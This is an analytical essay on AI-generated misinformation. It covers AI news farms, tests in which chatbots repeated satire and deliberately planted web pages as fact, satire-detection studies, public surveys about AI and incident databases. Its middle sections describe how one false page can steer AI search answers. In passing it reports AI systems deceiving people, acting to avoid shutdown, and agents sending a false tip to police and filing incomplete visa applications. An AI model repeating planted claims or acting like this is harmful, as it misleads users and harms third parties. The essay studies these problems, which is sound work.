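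*Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, 2026) used a panel of internet users to measure visits to 232 AI-generated news sites. In April 2026 these sites had 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million the previous October.

That is a large audience, but anyone who opened a single page in the month counts as a visitor. Visitors spent less time on each page than people did on traditional news sites, and looked at a third as many pages. The researchers picked the 232 sites from those that Google's Discover feed or Microsoft's MSN portal recommended, so these are the successful ones among nearly 15,000 sites.

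Google supplied more than 60% of the traffic to these sites and Meta 17%. Many visitors probably weren't looking for such sites, because Discover shows people stories they haven't searched for. This supports half of the 2023 argument. Attention does decide what spreads, but recommendation software directs much of that attention and can wrongly infer what readers want. Manach says two publishers made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site, partly because people spent time scrutinising a deceptive article and writing complaints, which Google's system treated as a sign that they liked it.

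Producing articles cheaply also helps a publisher get recommended. Manach has seen one journalist publish 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the chances that Discover or MSN would pick one. If each version had a 1% chance, to use an invented figure, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A publisher who can produce 100 versions therefore gets a larger share of the audience's attention, which hasn't grown in total.

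Defenders of the 2023 argument can reasonably reply to all these figures that AI-written sites may have taken their readers from low-quality human-written sites. If so, traffic to AI sites could quadruple without people reading any more low-quality material than before. A similar objection applies to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), which reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. Fakers may have changed their tools without producing more fakes, or fact-checkers may have become more interested in AI.

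To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how much false news people see in total, from any author, before and after it became cheap to generate. The traffic figures don't measure this, but they do rule out the strongest version of the objection, that nobody would read the extra material.

The kind of material that does well is consistent with the idea that fakes succeed by giving audiences what they already want. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts that users of X had flagged, and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertaining subjects. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, reports that AI-generated "news" channels on YouTube draw large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-leaning American states.

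However, the 2023 argument about quantity doesn't address the loss of effort as evidence that a source is genuine. In the invented example, sending the reporter a few hundred forgeries would be enough to make genuine sources hard to believe, even if the public never read any of the forgeries.

The evidence is also less reassuring about technology news than about news in general. Manach found that in the summer of 2025, AI-generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most, but 33% of the 120 technology sites that Google News recommended most. People in France who followed technology through Google News were therefore quite likely to see machine-written articles, possibly including some about AI. The count of sites doesn't show how many of those articles were false.

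## Tests of chatbots and search engines on satire and planted stories

Google now puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that this has cut the traffic Google sends to other websites by as much as 70% for some kinds of search. People read the answer without opening the original page, so they see only the parts of it that the software included.

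In informal tests, chatbots and search engines have repeated jokes and planted stories as fact. The strongest models explain satire very well, but the best evidence for this comes from a study in which the models were told the articles were satirical.

### From a web page to an answer

A chatbot can answer from what it learned in training, or it can first search the web for pages that match the question. In 2024 Google explained in *AI Overviews* that its overviews rely on the search engine's normal ranking and show only information that top results support. This makes the software less likely to invent something, but a false claim gets through if a top result contains it.

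Google published the post after people shared odd overviews, including one about eating rocks. Hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost nobody had written about it seriously, a gap that search specialists call a data void. But there was a satirical article on the subject, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. Germain recalls that the overview cited Berkeley geologists as recommending at least one small rock a day.

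After retrieving a page, the software extracts the passages that answer the question. It can easily leave out a satire notice, which doesn't answer the question, especially if the notice is in a footer or on another page. A language model then restates the claim, usually in the same even tone it uses for facts. The reader loses much the same cues as when a friend shares a screenshot, but the claim now seems to come from Google or OpenAI. Germain notes that a person who finds his boasts on his own website can at least suspect him of bias.

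Chatbots sometimes name the publisher of a joke without saying that it is a joke. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check 2,709 answers that free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were reporting. It also altered the quotation and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of this. Gemini might have done less harm by naming no source, since readers of the Boston Globe's satirical front page trusted it more when it carried the newspaper's name than when it carried The Onion's.

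The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives two more examples, both from Perplexity. One answer about Musk's gesture cited the Dutch site De Speld without mentioning that it was satirical. Another, on why people hate Tesla, used a satirical column as evidence that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and problems with sources were the most common kind. They did not count mistakes about satire separately, so the study can't show how common those are. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have steered Gemini towards Radio France's comedy.

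### Roundabouts, hot dogs and an eye disease

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site in Wales, and used to publish a fake story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon. On 1 April 2025 he searched for his old stories and found Google's AI presenting the record as real, according to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*.

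Google's software may not have used the page Black had corrected. A larger news website had copied the story the day after he published it, and the copy stayed online despite his efforts to have it removed. The BBC's screenshot also shows an article about the record directly below the overview, published by LearnDrive, a site for learner drivers. If the overview drew on one of those pages, Black could not have prevented the mistake by labelling his own. Google told the BBC it was looking into it, but there appears to be no published account of what it found.

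In February 2026, Germain spent 20 minutes writing a deliberately false page for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking when he asked about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to his BBC article, which eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* quotes at length.

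Some of the chatbots' answers described the page as a possible joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat the page more seriously. He gives no counts, so this is only an impression. If it is right, the chatbots used the page's description of itself as evidence, much as readers do with a satire notice. But a denial of satire is much weaker evidence than a satire notice, because someone planting a false story has good reason to call it serious.

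The subject was another data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for it is a flat line, so one page could easily dominate the results. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page naming herself the winner of a later contest, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then. They included the BBC article in which he admitted making it up, which suggests that debunking a false claim can help it in search.

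In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The listed lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

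By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, which implied that it existed, so the answers to questions about symptoms are better evidence. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

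She designed the experiment to show how false information gets into training data. However, the April answers came only a few months after the first posts, which is little time to train and release a new model. At least some of the answers seem more likely to have come from live web search.

Other researchers missed the clues too and cited the work in a peer-reviewed paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to chatbots. The journal Cureus later retracted that paper, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*.

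All three tests used only false stories, so a chatbot that dismissed every story as a joke would have passed them. No one reported how often each system repeated the claim when asked the same question many times.

### What has changed since

After the rock-eating answer, Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and humour in AI Overviews. Black's joke about roundabouts still appeared there about a year later.

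On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to say that they also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links the change to the BBC's reporting, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced. In June Google began a round of enforcement that covers this rule. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites a Cornell Tech paper that found a single planted comment can change what an AI recommends. The rule also targets deliberate manipulation, so it may not cover cases like that of Black, who was only trying to amuse his neighbours.

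Retests of the planted stories are hard to interpret. Soon after Germain's article appeared, eDiscovery Today put the hot-dog question to ChatGPT, which replied that no such ranking was known. Gemini mentioned Germain's page but called it satirical and "designed to test AI search capabilities". That description probably came from the published explanation, since it could hardly have come from the page.

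Revealing a hoax didn't always stop Google from repeating it. Germain had also planted a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and admitted in his BBC article that he had made it up. When Scientific American later interviewed him, the interviewer searched for the subject, and Google's overview still included praise for the invented officers.

Testing chatbots on bixonimania has the same problem. The preprint server has removed both papers, and the disease now has a Wikipedia page, so a chatbot that gets it right today may just have found an account of the hoax. The case can also look more recent than it is, because OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) dates the incident to April 2026, although the quoted answers are from two years earlier.

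### Detecting satire and explaining it

Small programs trained for the task can often separate satire from other misleading material. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested models on 20,000 Reddit post titles, half of them satirical and half misleading or manipulated. The most accurate model was right 87.6% of the time. Horne and Adalı's earlier and much simpler program was right only 55% of the time at separating satirical from fabricated headlines, but it was tested on different data. The Reddit test included no true news, so it didn't measure how often the model would mistake a real report for satire.

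General-purpose models do worse on less familiar material. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested whether models could detect satire in sentences that mix languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, was right 62.4% of the time without special training and 73.9% with it.

In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) had language models explain satire, which is a different task from detecting it. They collected 500 articles from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and 500 from The Onion. Four small open models explained articles from both sites, and two much stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, explained 100 articles from Betoota. All the models could search the web.

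Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on two measures. The "target" score measured whether the answer identified the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article, and the "explanation" score measured how well it explained how the satire worked. Each tested model answered under two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a straightforward explanation. The narrator prompt asked the model to treat the supposed journalist as an unreliable narrator and explain, step by step, how the surface story differed from what the writer meant. The table shows average scores for Betoota.

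| Model | Target, plain | Target, narrator | Explanation, plain | Explanation, narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 1.97 | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.14 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations, but the idea of a narrator probably wasn't the reason. A prompt with the same four steps and no mention of narrators did even better in seven of eight comparisons.

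About half of the small models' answers got the lowest target score, often because they restated invented characters and events as fact. One article was about a woman who pauses her scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A model described her as a real influencer with more than 38,000 Instagram followers and a LinkedIn profile. The models made these errors even though both prompts told them they were analysing satire.

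The scores depend heavily on the judge, which had the article and the answer but no verified account of the real events, so it could have given a confident mistake a high score. To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues rated 50 of Llama's answers themselves. Their target ratings agreed well with one another (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their explanation ratings did not (0.36). The judge gave those answers an average target score of 1.98, lower than the researchers' average of 2.70.

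The target scores are therefore the more trustworthy of the two, and the judge's harshness can't explain the whole gap between small and large models. That gap matters for everyday searches because a company that answers huge numbers of questions has a reason to use a cheaper model than its best one.

### When the joke is on a real news site

The small models had higher target scores for The Onion than for Betoota in all eight comparisons, although one gap was only 0.01 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models may know American satire better, but the two sites also differ in style and subject. A model that does well on The Onion may have learned much more about that site than about jokes. Gupta and colleagues similarly criticize earlier programs for learning shortcuts from writing style instead of the content of the joke.

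Black's prank offered no such shortcuts, because he wrote it for a real local news site and its claim was plausible. Cwmbran is a new town, and new towns tend to have many roundabouts. TechSpot argues that language models probably recognise outlets such as The Onion but treated Black's story as fact because Cwmbran Life is an actual news site. Google's spam policies contain a rule that could have the same effect, which is that Google generally presumes a page matches the overall quality of the rest of its site. The rule concerns ranking, not truth, but it could help a joke rank higher if the stories around it are honest.

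Even a good detector would have trouble identifying jokes on ordinary news sites, because they are so rare there. Suppose a local site publishes one joke for every 1,000 true stories, and a story contains a style cue that is 20 times as common in jokes as in true stories. The odds that this story is a joke are 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%, so a detector that always chose the more likely answer would label it as news.

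The date could change that. If one in three stories the site publishes on 1 April is a joke, the same cue raises the odds that a story is a joke to 20 to 2, or about 91%. A summary that leaves out the date removes one of the best clues. Software could check the date before answering, but that would not help with an undated copy on a site for learner drivers.

None of these tests used jokes about AI, but such jokes could easily fall into data voids. When Reddit users invented Le Chaton Fat, nobody had written anything serious about a model of that name, so an early search might have found little except fake launch announcements and charts. Software that filters out odd stories could also wrongly leave out true ones, such as the report of Albania's "pregnant" AI minister. To measure both errors, researchers would have to ask chatbots about invented and true stories that are equally strange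 and come from the same ordinary news sites.

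## Surveys and headline experiments on what the public believes about AI

A false story about AI can change what readers think the technology can do, what they think has gone wrong with it, or how much they worry about it. Whether it leaves them worse informed depends partly on what they believed before. Surveys give a rough idea of those beliefs, and one large set of experiments measured how headlines about AI's dangers change them. But those headlines came from real news, so the effect of false ones has to be inferred.

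### How much people know about AI

In February 2026, 48% of American adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Asked which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*.

More Americans have tried AI tools, but they don't feel any better informed about AI. In March 2026, 45% said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about it, compared with 47% the previous April (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

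People's reports of how much they have heard about AI are rough. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,240 people this question, then asked them again about four months later. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some people had probably followed the news more closely in between, but others must have changed their idea of what counts as "a lot".

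A few pollsters have tested knowledge of AI directly. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to say, without looking it up, what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% knew that it means "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Even among people who use AI every day, 41% knew. However, someone can understand chatbots well without knowing the abbreviation.

YouGov's article also shows that people can get a wrong idea about AI without any hoax. One heading says more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but according to the figures below it, 81% had used AI at some point and 18% used it daily.

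In 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Nearly half of respondents thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. Fewer than a third correctly said that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. The database answer is understandable because ChatGPT can search the web, but even then it composes its reply word by word. Someone who imagines a database may assume that somebody entered any false answer ChatGPT gives.

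Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults whether they agreed with statements about AI errors. The table paraphrases five of the statements.

| Statement | Correct response | Gave it | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Gave the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
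| A definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong | Agree | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | Disagree | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | Disagree | 49% | 36% | 15% |

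People did worst on the last two statements, which concern why AI makes mistakes. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a tendency to agree with any survey statement would raise scores in the first two rows and lower them in the other three. But that can't explain why people did so much better on the statement about the internet than on the two below it.

### What people think AI can do

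Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Respondents had already read a description of AI that said some AI technologies can work without human supervision.

Agreeing with the statement isn't clearly wrong, because a person usually gives an AI agent its task. But people who take it literally will have trouble believing a report that an AI system did something nobody asked for. They may reject the report or assume that someone secretly gave the order.

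Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the most direct test of what people think AI can do. The polling company asked 2,000 American adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within some number of years, or would never have it. Of those surveyed, 24% got 12 or more right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

Most people knew that AI could already recommend films and translate text. Just under half answered correctly that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Because AI already has these abilities, respondents could underestimate it or be unsure on these questions, but could not overestimate it.

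Respondents were also good at identifying things that AI could not do, such as running a successful company. This suggests that they underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, though a different list of abilities could have changed that result. The answer key also treats it as settled that AI cannot feel genuine emotions, which is open to dispute.

The poll gives another reason to distrust people's ratings of their own knowledge. Among those who called their knowledge of AI advanced or expert, 25% expected something to prevent the development of AI as capable as human experts. The figure was 26% among people with low test scores and 8% among people with high scores. A survey that used self-described experts to represent informed opinion would therefore have been misleading.

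High scorers were also more worried. For example, 79% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the high scorers were also older and better educated, so the poll can't establish whether learning what AI can do makes people more concerned. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, campaigns for strict regulation of AI and so has an interest in the conclusion that it does.

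People can overestimate one country's AI while underestimating AI in general. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was ahead and 33% weren't sure. The strongest publicly available models come from American companies, although "more advanced" could also refer to robots or how widely a country uses AI.

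### Few surveys ask about incidents

There is much less evidence on whether people know which AI incidents have happened. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) comes closest to testing this. The pollsters told respondents that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children, then asked how they felt about it. In reply, 34% expressed outrage or disgust, and 13% said they hadn't heard about it.

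The 13% is a minimum, because the pollster did not ask whether people had heard of the incident. Someone who first learned of it from the poll could simply have called it disgusting. Respondents also had little reason to doubt the account, so their answers don't show whether they would have believed the same story on social media.

A better survey would mix real incidents with invented ones and ask people whether they had heard of each incident and whether they thought it had happened. Suppose 60% said they had heard of a real incident, but 25% said the same of an invented one. The difference of 35 percentage points would be a better guide to awareness than the 60%. Answers to the second question would show how many people believed the invented incidents and how many rejected the real ones.

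Such a survey should also ask where people get their news about AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the main sources included social media, traditional news outlets and science communicators. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results and 13% get news from chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read an AI summary, so some people may not know that AI wrote what they read. People often share satire on social media without its source, and AI summaries can repeat it as fact.

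### Does the public expect too little of AI?

Forecasts can also show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI progress, because they can be checked later. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

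The table lists some predictions by forecasters other than Todd. The "time horizon" in its second row is the length of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Forecasters | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
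| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecast was still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

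Forecasters underestimated AI's technical ability and revenue, but most correctly predicted that it would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Test scores were also hard to forecast for anyone unfamiliar with how they tend to rise. Todd says he had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Members of the public probably made the same mistake, so a low forecast on such a test does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of AI.

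Other evidence, however, suggests that much of the public expects AI to advance quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

The wording may have encouraged early dates. Before answering, respondents read that several leading companies were working on expert-level AI and that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. However, few respondents thought superhuman AI would follow that quickly, so they did not simply accept everything they read. The two-year deadline runs until autumn 2027, so Todd could not have scored it.

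The two results are compatible. A person may expect extraordinary AI soon, because everyone seems to be talking about it, and still not know what current systems can do. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about two-thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast and only 2% said it was moving too slowly. These answers don't show whether people underestimate AI, since someone can underestimate it and still want it to slow down.

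If people mostly underestimate what AI can already do, false stories that belittle it, such as the claim that Builder.ai's software was really 700 engineers, should move them further from the truth. A hoax that exaggerates AI's abilities could leave a reader with a more accurate idea of those abilities in general, though for a bad reason and with a false belief about what happened. After learning it was a hoax, the reader may go back to underestimating AI and trust true reports less than before.

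This is an inference, because none of these surveys measured beliefs before and after a hoax. But it suggests that a correction should explain both what the hoax got wrong and what AI can actually do.

### What headlines about AI dangers do

Many AI hoaxes are frightening, and some critics worry that frightening stories distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular fiction distorts public understanding of AI and that stories about superintelligence may draw attention away from more pressing problems. Researchers have since tested the second claim.

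Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present problems such as biased decisions, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

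Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each possible outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The table compares people who read about threats to humanity with the control group. The last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, which matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

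| Rating | Experiment | Change in points | Scale | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to threaten humanity | First | +0.28 | 1–5 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | 1–5 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.31 | 1–10 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | +0.18 | 1–5 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | 1–5 | No |
| | Third | +0.14 | 1–10 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | +0.36 | 1–10 | No |
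| | Third | +0.07 | 1–10 | No |
| Seriousness of present harms | Second | −0.42 | 1–10 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | +0.11 | 1–10 | No |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of threatening humanity. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, found a rise of only about 3%.

There was little evidence that frightening headlines distracted people from present harms. Only one rating of present harms fell, in the second experiment, and the third experiment, which had a larger sample, did not replicate the drop. Whatever they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than of threatening humanity, and considered present harms more likely.

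But the critics' argument covers more than the experiments tested. People can rate two dangers as both serious, but space in newspapers and time in parliament are limited. The ratings don't show whether stories about extinction crowd out other subjects there, or how long the effect on readers lasted.

The experiments are also weak evidence of how a hoax would work. Participants read five headlines on one theme, whereas someone who encounters a hoax may see only one story, which would suggest a smaller effect. But a vivid account of a machine killing its operator may be more memorable than a general warning, and people may see it many times. Hoes and Gilardi did not tell anyone that a headline was false, so they could not measure how much of an effect remains after a correction.

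Researchers could test whether a correction undoes the effect of a hoax by showing one group an invented incident, a second group the same incident followed by a correction, and a third group neither. They would then ask all three groups about the incident and about AI's abilities in general. If the second group rated AI's abilities higher than the third did, the hoax would still be affecting beliefs after the correction. If it rated them lower, the correction would have more than cancelled the hoax's effect. At the end, the researchers would have to tell all participants that the incident was invented.

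### True reports that people dismiss

Some true reports about AI sound at least as unlikely as the hoaxes. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that one of its tests in July had affected a real software project. Also in October, Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models. These included the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and the submission of 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

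There is good evidence that these stories are true, although a reader who has just learned that the food delivery document was forged could reasonably suspect them too. In both cases, the organisation that ran the tests reported what had gone wrong, and organisations seldom have a motive to invent embarrassing stories about themselves.

A true report is harder for readers to judge when an organisation denies it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Such denials become more believable as people learn more about fakes.

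In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested how people react when politicians falsely call real scandals misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had written for the politicians. Some of the responses made this false claim. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

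Both versions increased support for the politician, and they worked better than staying silent or apologising. They worked when people read about the scandal but had little effect when people saw it on video. They did not reduce trust in the media generally.

The result for video may be out of date, because the experiments predate cheap and common AI-generated video that looks convincing. Viewers who know how easy it is to fake a video may now be more likely to believe a politician who says a video is fake.

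Schiff and colleagues studied politicians, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference. A politician has loyal supporters who want to believe a denial. A company may have fewer, although its investors and keenest customers might also want to believe it. Denials worked best against text, which would help a company because most evidence about AI incidents is text, such as logs, internal documents and screenshots of conversations.

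An example with invented numbers shows how easily produced fakes could make a denial more effective, even if companies become no more dishonest. Suppose newspapers receive 80 true and 20 false reports of AI accidents. The companies deny all the false reports and half of the true ones. The second row of the table adds 60 false reports. In the third row, companies also deny every true report.

| Situation | True reports denied | False reports denied | Chance that a denied report is true |
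|---|---|---|---|
| Few fakes | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Many fakes | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Many fakes, and companies deny everything | 80 | 80 | 50% |

A denied report is probably true in the first row and probably false in the second, although the true reports and how companies respond to them are the same in both. In the third row, a denial carries no information because everyone issues one. A sensible reader would ignore denials in that case, but still have only an even chance of being right about any report.

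Unlike the readers in the example, real readers have to guess what share of reports are fake. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 51% thought AI would harm the accuracy of online news over the next ten years, and 12% thought it would help. If readers overestimate how many reports are already fake, a company would gain more from a false denial than it would if they knew the true share.

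Readers can check a story that accuses a company by looking for evidence the company doesn't control, such as a police record, a court filing or a statement from the person harmed. The Philadelphia police, for instance, could say whether they had received the murder tip.

### How incident databases deal with hoaxes

Researchers and officials who want to know what has gone wrong with AI often start with a public database of incidents. If a hoax gets into one, it can affect research and policy, and chatbots may cite it.

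Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to include it. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm can be merely alleged, editors can record an event before anyone has proved what happened, and an entry doesn't guarantee that the story is true. The definition doesn't mention satire, so editors have to use their judgement to keep it out.

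The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically and uses AI to sort them. It relies on established news outlets, which should exclude most satire taken directly from satirical sites. This helps less when a broadcaster repeats a joke as fact, as Rossiya One did, because the joke then comes from a news outlet. An entry can also mislead readers about when something happened, as the monitor's entry on the invented eye disease did.

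If editors screened more strictly and accepted only incidents that the company had confirmed, they would exclude most hoaxes, but companies could also remove true incidents by denying them. A database could avoid this by listing unconfirmed reports separately and stating the evidence for each. Researchers could then count the confirmed incidents and still see the rest, and editors could move reports between the lists as evidence arrived.
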